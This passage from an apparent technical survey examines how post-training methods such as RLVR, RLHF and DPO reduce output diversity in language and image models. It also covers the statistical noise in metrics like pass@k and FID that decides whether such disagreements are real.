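| W-RF, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 |
| W-RF, stopped after 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 |
| W-RF with BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 |

BBG kept most of the gain in pass@1 without a loss in pass@256. Stopping training early achieved much of the same effect and needed no new method. BBG's largest improvement, from 53.3 to 63.3 on AIME 2025, is three problems out of 30, and each result comes from a single training run.

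Weight averaging also helped in Countdown. Zhou and Li mixed layers 20 to 28 of their late model with the same layers from step 50. Coverage rose from 0.111 to 0.152, and pass@1 went from 0.278 to 0.305, though the change in pass@1 was within the margin of error. Taking half of the attempts from each checkpoint raised coverage further, to 0.211, but lowered pass@1 to 0.161. Asking the late model for a different method had almost no effect.

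Training data also matter. Zhou and Li fine-tuned a related 3-billion-parameter model on several listed solutions per puzzle, reaching a coverage of 0.709 and a pass@1 of 0.333. The late GRPO model had a higher pass@1, 0.429, but a coverage of 0.268. When they increased the number of example solutions per puzzle from one to eight, coverage rose from 0.471 to 0.766.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always lower pass@k when it raises pass@1. OLMo-3 7B went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then RLVR. Over six sets of mathematics problems, RLVR raised its pass@1 from 0.508 to 0.613 and its pass@64 from 0.784 to 0.828, and the variety of first calculations fell only slightly. In Qwen2.5-7B, RLVR applied directly to the original model raised pass@1 from 0.379 to 0.510 and left pass@64 almost unchanged, but the share of distinct solutions fell from 0.78 to 0.44. The models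 differ in many ways besides the order of training, so this comparison doesn't show that the earlier stages protected OLMo-3.

Distillation can also raise pass@k at every $k$. Yue and colleagues found this when they compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 with the original model. Those solutions could include approaches that the original would rarely have produced, whereas the distilled image models that lost coverage mostly learned from their own samples.

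### Training on pass@k can lower pass@1

Developers who care about pass@k can train on it directly by rewarding a group of attempts when at least one succeeds, but this can raise pass@k while lowering pass@1. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 in five separate runs. After 500 steps, average pass@8 had risen from 83.8 to 85.5 per cent, and average pass@1 had fallen from 70.1 to 67.7 per cent.

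Raising pass@1 and raising pass@k can't conflict on a single problem, because pass@k rises whenever the success rate does. They can conflict across problems because pass@k weights each problem by $k(1-p_x)^{k-1}$, the same factor as in the overtraining argument. At $k=8$, a problem with a success rate of 5 per cent has a weight of 5.6, and one with a success rate of 90 per cent has a weight of less than one millionth. Training on pass@8 therefore gives almost no weight to any harm to the easier problem.

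If an update raises the success rate on the hard problem from 5 to 10 per cent and lowers it on the easy one from 90 to 80 per cent, average pass@8 rises from 0.67 to 0.78, while average pass@1 falls from 0.475 to 0.45. Barakat and colleagues call this negative prompt interference, where changing the shared parameters to improve the model on one prompt makes it worse on another. If the hard problems don't interfere with the easy ones in this way, training on pass@k need not lower pass@1.

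To check that this was happening, they measured the cosine of the angle between the directions in which each goal would move the parameters. It was slightly positive at the start (0.03), negative by step 125 and −0.25 at the end, so the two goals came into conflict as pass@1 declined. They found similar conflicts in two larger models, but there they had selected only very easy and very hard problems, which makes a conflict more likely.

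Interference could also be the missing step in the overtraining account. Reversing the update in the example raises the success rate on the easy problem from 80 to 90 per cent and lowers it on the hard one from 10 to 5 per cent. Pass@1 then rises while pass@8 falls, although neither problem has lost a correct solution entirely. Barakat and colleagues measured interference only while training on pass@8, so whether it causes the fall in pass@k under ordinary RLVR is still untested.

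## Does the pattern hold for writing and other tasks without a correct answer?

A program can't mark stories, summaries or advice right or wrong, so evaluators score the quality of each answer using a reward model, human preferences or a language model as judge. They also can't use pass@k, which needs a checker, so they measure variety directly by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing their wording, meaning or ideas.

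Comparing texts by wording and comparing them by meaning can give different results. Two stories about a lighthouse keeper who befriends a ghost can have the same plot but share almost no phrases. Measures of wording usually count distinct short sequences of words. One of them, EAD (expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams), corrects for length. Measures of meaning usually take the mean pairwise distance between sentence embeddings.

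### Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then fine-tunes the language model to score well on it. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning for summarising Reddit posts. The RLHF model started from the supervised one, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, so the comparison isolates the effect of RLHF. GPT-4, used in place of human judges, rated the RLHF model's summaries higher, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which neither model had trained on.

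Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries from each model for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference. In early tests on general instructions, they also found no meaningful difference in variety. They suspect their measures suit short texts. RLHF models also tend to write longer answers, which can distort the comparison. The study is therefore good evidence of lost variety in short summaries, but not in longer writing.

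A stronger KL penalty lowered both quality and variety, in line with Yue and colleagues' result for pass@128.

### One model family, stage by stage

Kirk and colleagues' comparison can't show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety after each stage for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code and stories.

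The Think version trained on reasoning examples from two other models. The Instruct version started from Think as it stood after supervised training, and trained on examples from a broader set of sources. Both then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and then with reinforcement learning. RL-Zero applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives changes in variety of meaning as percentages of the base model's variety.

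| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Stories showed the sharpest disagreement between quality and variety. The mean distance between stories for the same prompt fell from 0.54 to about 0.20 in both Think and Instruct, and the Vendi Score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Yet a language-model judge preferred their stories to the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons. Wording became more varied, with Think's EAD rising from 0.23 to 0.80, so an evaluator who measured only wording would have reported a gain in variety. RL-Zero kept almost all of its variety on stories, but the judge preferred them to the base model's only half the time.

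One proposed cause is typicality bias, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as annotators' systematic preference for familiar text. Suppose raters score an answer by its true quality $q(x)$ plus a bonus for being typical, $\alpha \log p_{\text{ref}}(x)$. The optimum under a KL penalty then becomes

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\exp\!\big(q(x)/\beta\big).$$

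If the original model opens a story one way 60 per cent of the time and another, equally good way 40 per cent of the time, and $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$, the odds of the first opening rise from 1.5 to $1.5^5$, or 7.6, so it appears 88 per cent of the time. Without the bias, the optimum would keep the original 60/40 split.

*Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites research by Hamilton and Mimno that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in models' stories to preference data. Most of the loss in Think came before DPO, so preference data can't directly explain it. But Think's two teachers had themselves been post-trained, so their examples may have carried the same bias.

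### Do unusable answers count as variety?

If the base model's stories were so much worse, part of the lost variety may have been bad stories. Karouzos and colleagues could test this only on six tasks with checkable answers, not on stories, by measuring variety again among the correct outputs alone. On a test of following exact instructions, 83 per cent of the fall in variety remained. On mathematics, 57 to 64 per cent remained, and on two sets of programming problems, 38 per cent and less than 10 per cent.

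Suppose a base model gives ten answers to a prompt. Four are usable and all different, and the other six are unusable, each in its own way. The tuned model gives ten usable answers of five kinds, two of each. Tuning has reduced the number of distinct answers from ten to five but raised the number of distinct usable answers from four to five.

| Measure | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers, usable or not | 10 | 5 |
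| Different usable answers | 4 | 5 |
| Pairs of usable answers that differ | 6 of 6 (100%) | 40 of 45 (89%) |

After fine-tuning, variety halves if we count all answers but rises slightly if we count only usable ones. The second row matters most to someone who will ask only ten times. But the third row shows that the tuned model's good answers repeat more, which is more relevant to mode collapse. The comparison also depends on the number of attempts. The base model would need about 25 attempts to give ten usable answers, and if those were also all different, it would offer ten kinds.

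Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found the same combination in real models. They wrote 108 programming prompts that specify the input but leave open what to compute, and sampled 32 programs for each. They counted a program as usable if it ran without errors on every test input, and two programs as the same if they gave the same outputs. Post-trained models as a group scored higher than base models on variety of usable programs, and Llama models tuned with DPO or reinforcement learning scored higher than supervised ones because more of their programs worked. Among usable programs alone, however, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the supervised ones.

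For stories, Shypula and colleagues had a language model rate the quality of each story, $V$, and the similarity of each pair, both from 0 to 1. The variety of a pair is

$$V(a)\,V(b)\,\big(1-\text{Sim}(a,b)\big).$$

Preference-tuned models scored higher than supervised or base models on this measure, but lower without the quality terms. As with Olmo 3, their wording was more varied than the base models', though in code it was less varied.

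The quality terms can raise the score even when variety falls sharply. If quality rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the difference between two stories falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the score rises from 0.150 to 0.162. The formula for programs also counts a usable and an unusable program as different, so a model that wrote one working program five times and failed five times would score 0.56, while one that wrote the same program ten times would score 0. These results show that tuning can make a set of answers more useful, but they don't rule out a loss of variety among the good ones.

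Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, make the stronger case that little of value disappears. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its tuned version, Llama 2 Chat, on 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones. On the contested questions, the average word overlap among five answers rose from 0.17 to 0.36, and GPT-4's helpfulness rating rose from 2.21 to 4.78 out of 5. They then checked how much of each base answer the tuned model's answer covered. On the open-ended questions, base answers with content that the tuned model left out tended to be unhelpful.

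The tuned model's answers to the contested questions were also about eleven times as long as the base model's, and they often presented both sides where the base model had answered yes or no. Five two-sided answers are more alike than a mixture of yes and no, but a person who reads only one answer learns more from a two-sided one.

This explanation is convincing for questions of that kind but applies less well to fiction, because one story can't contain five alternative plots. Even on the contested questions, removing poor answers may not explain all of the increased similarity. When Lake and colleagues prompted the base model with instructions and three example answers, it achieved 70 per cent of the tuned model's gain in helpfulness with only about a third of the increase in word overlap.

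Fine-tuning can also produce the opposite disagreement. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) tested models on writing essay feedback and mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning made outputs 20.6 per cent less similar in meaning and 12.6 per cent less similar in wording, but only 75 per cent of the feedback comments were acceptable. Among acceptable outputs, the mix of teaching approaches hardly changed.

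### Counting kinds of answer

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, treat two answers as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. They trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs that they had labelled by this rule. It agreed with human labels on 79 per cent of 100 held-out pairs. They then counted the kinds among ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts, and combined the count with quality:

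$$\text{utility} = \frac{n_1u_1 + 0.8\,n_2u_2 + 0.8^2\,n_3u_3 + \dots + 0.8^9\,n_{10}u_{10}}{1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots + 0.8^9}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, as rated by a reward model, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer is of a new kind and 0 otherwise. Later answers count for less because the formula assumes a user has a 0.8 chance of asking for another answer after each one.

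| Model | Kinds among ten answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| One perfect answer, repeated ten times | 1 | 2.24 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely exceeds the last row, which follows from the formula. The small Llama model gave the most kinds of answer but had much lower utility than Gemma, so many of its extra answers must have been poor. All 20 models in the study had already been tuned, so the results don't show how much variety each one lost in tuning.

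Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. But this compares eight people with repeated samples from one model. As Zhang and colleagues point out, one person who was asked the same question eight times would probably repeat an answer too.

### Sameness across different models

Fine-tuning one model can make its answers more alike or move them closer to another model's, but it can't make two dozen other models give similar answers. That similarity requires a common cause, such as shared training data.

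*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar answers were within and between models, using 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. Within a single model, the average cosine similarity between answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on synthetic text as possible causes, but did not test either.

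*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the models in Jiang and colleagues' original study to assess how high a similarity of 0.8 is. Answers to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, but those answers differ in topic as well as idea. When two answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61 per cent of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 with one sampling method, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts implies.

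Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers seemed to form two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues gave a similar prompt to 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had a language model label the comparisons in the 750 answers. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. In the original models' answers, the figures were 90.2 and 3.3 per cent. The answers had one dominant idea and many rare ones. Time also produced some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried.

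People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may partly be reproducing a human habit. Neither group has a human baseline to test this. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers from crowdworkers but discarded them, suspecting that language models had written most of them.

### Can prompting bring the variety back?

A model that gives little variety under an ordinary prompt may still be able to produce other answers. When Zhang and colleagues kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three leading models roughly matched the variety of the eight people. Similarly, in the Countdown puzzles, a model could still complete solutions that it almost never started any more.

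Verbalized Sampling does something similar in one request. The user asks for, say, five jokes with a probability for each, and then draws one according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found it no better than a plain request for all the answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, the original Verbalized Sampling prompt reached coverage of 89.3 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, against 92.4 per cent for the plain request. With GPT-4o, the figures were 77.6 and 92.8 per cent. Most of GPT-4o's gap came from the prompt format, since a plain request in the same format reached only 76.3 per cent.

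More recent models also give more varied answers when asked to. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, asking GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.5-Flash for variety reduced similarity by 33.6 per cent in wording and 28.0 per cent in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, but they tested switching off Think's reasoning, not asking for different answers.

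It is less certain that these prompts produce more ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or to reject the most obvious metaphor, the embeddings became more spread out. Among answers that a language model could assign to an idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent. But the share of answers it couldn't assign to any idea roughly doubled, from 20 per cent to between 39 and 45 per cent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

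## How large must a disagreement be before it is more than noise?

Even if fine-tuning changed nothing that either metric measures, random variation would still move both scores a little. If their errors were independent, the scores would move in opposite directions half the time. A disagreement is therefore more than noise only if each change is large compared with that metric's noise floor, which is the spread in its scores when only random seeds or samples change.

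The noise floor depends on what one repeats. Generating new outputs from the same model shows sampling noise, while retraining with a new seed shows retraining noise, which can be much larger and takes far more compute to measure.

### Retraining changes FID more than resampling does

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured sampling noise and training noise in FID, using several hundred SiT networks trained on ImageNet. In the main experiment, they trained 25 networks with the same recipe but different seeds, and generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each. The average FID was 34.74. The standard deviation between sets from the same network was 0.137, or 0.4 per cent of the average. The standard deviation between the networks' own averages was 3.2 times as large, at 0.438, or 1.3 per cent. The 250 scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69.

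A training seed sets the network's initial weights, the order of the training pictures and the noise added to them at each step. Varying only the noise gave a standard deviation in FID of 0.336 between networks, compared with 0.294 for the initial weights alone and 0.221 for the order alone. When Dufour and colleagues fixed all three, tiny rounding differences between processors still made the final weights differ by about 5 to 6 per cent, but FID varied by only 0.047.

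Larger networks and longer training did not make FID proportionally more stable. Over four sizes of network and 19 checkpoints each, the relative spread between runs stayed between 0.74 and 2.06 per cent, with a median of 1.30. From this median, Dufour and colleagues derive a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average FID, $F$, of $N$ separately trained networks:

$$F \pm 1.96 \times 0.013 \times \frac{F}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

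For a single network with an FID of 15, the interval is ±0.38. Narrowing it to ±0.1 takes about 15 networks. (The paper says 25, which is the next number of networks it plots.)

A comparison between two models has to allow for the noise in both, which multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt 2$. If each recipe has been run once, the gap in FID must exceed about 3.6 per cent to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The paper's threshold for an inconclusive gap is 1.3 per cent in its abstract, 2 per cent in its list of recommendations, and 3 to 4 per cent in a passage on scale. The last is the safest for single runs, because two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 1.3 per cent nearly half the time, and by more than 2 per cent about a quarter of the time.

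Tuning the guidance strength separately for each network and set of samples roughly halved the relative spread, to 0.67 per cent. It also changed which networks ranked best, so the network with the best FID without guidance might not be the best one with it.

Dufour and colleagues rescored the same 250 sets with other metrics, and the balance between the two kinds of noise changed:

| Metric | Average | SD between networks | SD between samples | Ratio |
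|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 34.74 | 0.438 | 0.137 | 3.2 |
| Fréchet distance on DINOv2 | 708.6 | 6.1 | 1.27 | 4.8 |
| Precision | 0.485 | 0.0032 | 0.0028 | 1.1 |
| Coverage | 0.224 | 0.0018 | 0.0016 | 1.1 |
| Recall | 0.314 | 0.0012 | 0.0044 | 0.28 |

Recall is the exception because every new sample moves all of its spheres, while the spheres for precision and coverage surround the real pictures and don't move. The spread in recall between networks is no larger than one would expect from averaging ten noisy samples for each network, so this experiment detected no effect of retraining on recall. Drawing more samples from one model reduces the uncertainty in recall but leaves most of the uncertainty in FID.

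Even sampling noise is not always 0.4 per cent. *Learning When to Denoise* (2026) measured FID on three sets of 50,000 pictures from each model and reported standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.6 per cent, at FIDs between 1.0 and 2.6. A fixed percentage could therefore make small differences between very good models look more certain than they are.

### Do fine-tuned models vary as much?

Dufour and colleagues trained every network from scratch, and they describe their 1.3 per cent as a figure for one type of model on one dataset. Fine-tuned models start from the same trained weights, which removes one source of variation. When the team fixed the initial weights and varied both the data order and the training noise, 59 per cent of the usual spread remained, or about 0.75 per cent of FID. But those shared weights were random, and a network that has already learned most of what it will learn would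 presumably vary less between runs.

The nearest measurement is in *NoiseRater* (Zhao, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to select the noise that a diffusion model trains on. They resumed training from one shared checkpoint of a small ImageNet generator and repeated each run with two or three seeds. After 80,000 more steps, the standard deviation of FID was between 0.02 and 0.13, at FIDs of 56 to 62. Pooled over the nine configurations that varied the seed of this later training, the standard deviation was about 0.09, or 0.15 per cent of the FID. That is roughly a ninth of the spread in *The FID Lottery*. It is even below that study's sampling noise, so the *NoiseRater* runs may have generated their images from the same starting noise.

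This was continued training on the same data, not training on a reward. Reward fine-tuning could amplify small differences, because the model learns from its own outputs and an early lead for one kind of output tends to grow. For example, GX-Chen and colleagues' runs that rewarded 1 and 2 equally did not all settle on the same number. Passaro and colleagues' three runs with the MMD bonus differed by 0.015, or 7.5 per cent, in a variety score of about 0.200. There is no good reason to assume that 1.3 or 0.15 per cent applies to FID after reward fine-tuning, so a developer who needs the figure has to repeat the fine-tuning.

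### FID falls as the sample grows

Besides varying at random, FID is too high on average when the sample is small. If a model's features have total variance $V$, the squared distance between the mean of $N$ samples and the model's true mean is $V/N$ on average. That error adds to the mean term of FID even if the model is perfect, and errors in the estimated covariance raise FID further. *Demystifying MMD GANs* reports a strong bias even with 10,000 images, and shows that no estimator of FID can be unbiased for every distribution.

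Using the same number of images for every model does not solve this. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the measured value is approximately

$$\text{FID}_N \approx \text{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N},$$

where $K$ depends on the generator. They trained two small generators with identical architectures, and found that which one had the better FID depended on $N$.

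Suppose model A has a true FID of 10.0 and a $K$ of 20,000, while model B has a true FID of 10.3 and a $K$ of 10,000. With 10,000 images, A scores 12.0 and B scores 11.3, so B looks better. With 50,000, A scores 10.4 and B scores 10.5. The order changes at about 33,000 images.

A model that has narrowed during post-training has a smaller $V$, so it has a smaller bias from the mean. A small sample, such as the 64 images in Passaro and colleagues' measure of drift, can therefore hide some of the damage.

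To remove FID's finite-sample bias, Chong and Forsyth compute FID at 15 sample sizes, plot it against $1/N$ and extend the fitted line to $1/N = 0$. Their conclusion that no comparison at a fixed $N$ is reliable is too strong, because the bias can reverse a ranking only if it differs between the models by more than the true gap in their FIDs. Extrapolating is still a sensible precaution for gaps of a few per cent, and it takes little computation.

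### A collapse between two checkpoints?

*Manifold Percolation* (Tong, 2025) argues that FID can improve while a model collapses. Its alternative measure connects any two generated samples closer than a chosen distance, and finds the smallest distance at which half of all samples form one connected group. The "percolation shift" is this distance minus the corresponding distance for real data. A negative shift means the generated samples lie closer together than real ones do.

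Between epochs 180 and 270 of one training run, FID improved from 25.74 to 25.02 while the shift fell from −0.19 to −1.15. Tong describes the later checkpoint as having a "hidden fracture". The paper gives no error bar for either change, but one can borrow the percentages from *The FID Lottery* to judge the improvement of 0.72 in FID:

| Noise | SD of one FID | SD of a difference | Size of the change | Question it answers |
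|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.10 | 0.14 | about 5 SD | Do these two checkpoints differ? |
| Retraining | 0.33 | 0.47 | about 1.5 SD | Does the gap exceed what separates two runs of one recipe? |

The first comparison indicates that the later checkpoint really does have a lower FID. The second gives no firm basis for expecting other runs to improve between the same epochs, but it is too strict because it treats the checkpoints as if they came from separate runs. A run whose FID is low by chance at epoch 180 probably still has a low FID at epoch 270, and chance variation shared by the two checkpoints cancels out of the difference. If their FIDs had a correlation of 0.8 across runs, the change would be nearly three standard deviations, with sampling noise included.

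Both percentages come from a different model and dataset. The sampling figure also assumes 50,000 images, and Tong doesn't state how many the FID calculation used. If it used 5,000, the sampling noise would be about three times as large, and the change would be only about 1.6 standard deviations even by the first comparison.

The claim of collapse rests on the shift, and a sizeable fall in it would matter even if FID had not changed. At epoch 300 the shift was −1.12, very close to its value at epoch 270, which suggests that the fall was not just due to a bad sample. But two similar readings from one run are a poor substitute for an error bar, and they don't show that the shift would fall similarly in other runs.

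Over longer training, FID and the shift stopped disagreeing. By epoch 900, the shift had reached −2.89 and FID had risen to 39.58. Tong reports a correlation of −0.79 between them over the whole run and interprets it as a trade-off. But if Tong used raw FID, where lower is better, the negative correlation means that FID was generally worse when the samples were packed more tightly, so the two metrics mostly agreed.

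### Thirty problems are very few

Many studies of reasoning rely on AIME and its 30 problems a year. If a model gives one answer to each of $n$ problems and gets a share $p$ of them right, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 50 per cent accuracy on 30 problems, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points. The same formula applies to any simple share, such as Dynamic Degree. If 54 per cent of 72 clips move, the standard error is 5.9 points, so a fall to 3 per cent is far beyond noise, but a difference of a few points could be noise.

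The 9.1 points include chance variation in both which problems are on the test and which answers the model samples. Sampling more answers per problem reduces only the variation from sampling. A model that always solves 15 of the 30 problems and never solves the other 15 would score exactly 50 per cent every time, but its accuracy on 30 new, similar problems would still be uncertain by about 9 points.

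Sampling alone can shift a model's score by several points between evaluations. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) evaluated three models four times each, with one answer per problem. The standard deviation was 6 to 8 points on AIME 2024, but at most 0.6 on the much larger MATH test. *TGRL* (2026) averaged 16 answers per problem and found that standard deviations were typically 1 to 4 points on three competition tests.

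*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points for nine models, each evaluated with 20 seeds. The upper end is hard to explain by sampling alone, because independent answers to a fixed set of 30 problems give a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points. The largest figures may instead be the range between the best and worst runs. Even so, a gap of a few points on a test this small can be noise, since one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes a comparison in which the ranking changed when the test grew from 36 examples to 500.

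Some reasoning tests are more stable. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own questions, evaluated eight models on 20 random draws and found no significant differences between draws for any model.

Comparing two models on the same problems removes some of the noise, because a hard problem is usually hard for both. Suppose the original model solves 15 of 30 problems and the trained one solves 19, a gain of 13.3 points. Treating the two results as independent gives a standard error of 12.7 points. If the trained model solved five problems that the original missed, and missed only one that the original solved, the paired standard error is 7.8 points. Even so, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.22, so the gain could easily be chance.

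Pairing can also help with images, by giving both models the same prompts and random seeds. *Shiva-DiT* (2026) compared a faster image model with a fine-tuned reference this way, using five seeds. The faster model had the lower FID with every seed, by 0.74 to 1.36. The standard deviation of these five differences works out at 0.26, about the same as the largest spread for any single model (0.27), so it's unclear how much noise the pairing removed.

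### Pass@k when k is close to the number of samples

The usual estimator of pass@k is correct on average whenever the number of samples, $n$, is at least $k$, but its noise depends heavily on how far $n$ exceeds $k$. When $n = k$, each problem scores 1 if any answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so one lucky answer can raise a problem's score from 0 to 1.

If a model solves each of 30 problems 5 per cent of the time, its true pass@8 is 33.7 per cent. Estimating it from eight answers per problem gives a standard error of 8.6 points, which falls to about 2 points with 128 answers per problem.

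*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) measured this noise. It sampled 128 answers per problem from one model, divided them into 16 groups of eight, and computed pass@1 and pass@8 for each group. On AIME 2024, the standard deviation between groups was about 2 to 6 points.

Pass@256 has the same weakness when it is calculated from exactly 256 answers. A problem that the model solves once in 256 attempts on average will count as solved 63 per cent of the time, and two evaluations of the same model will give different results for it 46 per cent of the time. If 10 of 30 problems were like this and the model's results on the rest never changed, the score would have a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two such models' scores would have a standard error of 7 points. Chen and colleagues raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 by 10 points by gating training towards unsolved problems, which under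 these assumptions would be only 1.4 standard errors.

Retraining with a different seed adds further noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek three times, with different seeds. Accuracy on 1,000 questions was 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent. This 7.7-point range was wider than every effect of data or training method they had measured until then, and they withdrew five earlier conclusions. In the low-scoring run, 41 per cent of answers lacked the final line that the prompt requested, compared with 10 and 3 per cent in the others. Reasoning length hardly varied, at 132 to 152 words, so a single run may be enough for some properties.

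Three runs are too few to pin down the spread itself. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate how many runs each of two recipes needs in order to detect a difference $\Delta$ with 90 per cent probability:

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

With $\sigma = 4.4$ points, detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes about 40 runs per recipe.

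Other models vary much less. *SD-Search* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine, and repeated the training with five seeds. The standard deviation of the model's average score was 0.8 points, although on a test of only 125 questions the methods in the study varied by 2.2 to 2.8 points. These figures are for accuracy, and pass@k could vary more or less between training runs.

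### Two error bars, and how many metrics?

When two metrics disagree, the change in each needs an error bar. In reward fine-tuning, the per-instance score usually rises far beyond its noise because training optimises it. Whether the disagreement is real then depends almost entirely on whether the change in the population-level or set-level metric also exceeds its noise. That metric is often the noisier of the two and the one reported without an error bar.

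In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, selecting the noise for training improved average FID by 1.71, many times the spread between runs. In their separate comparison of fidelity and diversity, recall fell from 0.232 to 0.207. That comparison used one run per setting, but if the sampling noise of recall was similar to that in *The FID Lottery*, the fall is about four standard deviations. FID therefore probably did improve while recall worsened. Coverage also fell, and recall and coverage both fell further when the selection was stricter, which is hard to explain as chance.

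The risk of a false alarm grows when evaluators compute many metrics and report the pair that disagrees most. Suppose the reward has risen and the true distribution has not changed. If an evaluator computes five independent population-level metrics and counts any decline, at least one will look worse 97 per cent of the time. Requiring a decline of 1.96 standard deviations reduces the false-alarm rate to 12 per cent, but with 20 metrics it rises to 40 per cent. Real metrics are correlated, especially those that share an encoder, so the true rates are lower, but it is hard to know by how much.

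The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of metrics. With 20 metrics, a decline would have to exceed 3.0 standard deviations instead of 1.96. Dufour and colleagues list such corrections among the standard statistical tools that researchers on generative models seldom use. A permutation test, which reshuffles the two models' outputs, can give a p-value for each metric without a noise figure from elsewhere, but evaluators would still have to correct for the number of tests.

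Choosing among checkpoints causes the same problem. Tong compared epoch 270 with epoch 180, which Tong calls the run's "topological peak". The highest of many noisy readings is likely to be partly luck, so a later reading will tend to be lower even if the model hasn't changed. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the metric and checkpoints in advance, or by repeating the comparison that looked worst. New samples from the same two checkpoints are enough to test whether those checkpoints differ, but evaluators have to train again with a new seed to test whether the training method causes the difference.

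## Which further measurements tell collapse from the alternatives?

When average quality has risen but a population-level metric has got worse, no single further measurement can distinguish collapse from every other explanation. Each check below rules out one or two of the other explanations, and the checks that take less effort come first.

1. Repeat both measurements with new samples and, where affordable, new training seeds. This rules out chance.
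2. Measure the distance from the original model's outputs as well as from real data. This rules out a narrowness that existed before post-training.
3. Repeat the measurement with an encoder that took no part in training. This rules out a score that training has exploited.
4. Compare the outputs with the training examples and with held-out ones. This rules out copying.
5. Read precision and recall separately, or use a test with a signed result. This rules out damaged or overly scattered outputs.
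6. Measure variety among outputs for the same prompt as well as over all prompts. This rules out a shift that left variety intact.
7. Raise the original model to the same average quality and compare variety again. This rules out a loss that the gain in quality made unavoidable.

### The reference and the encoder

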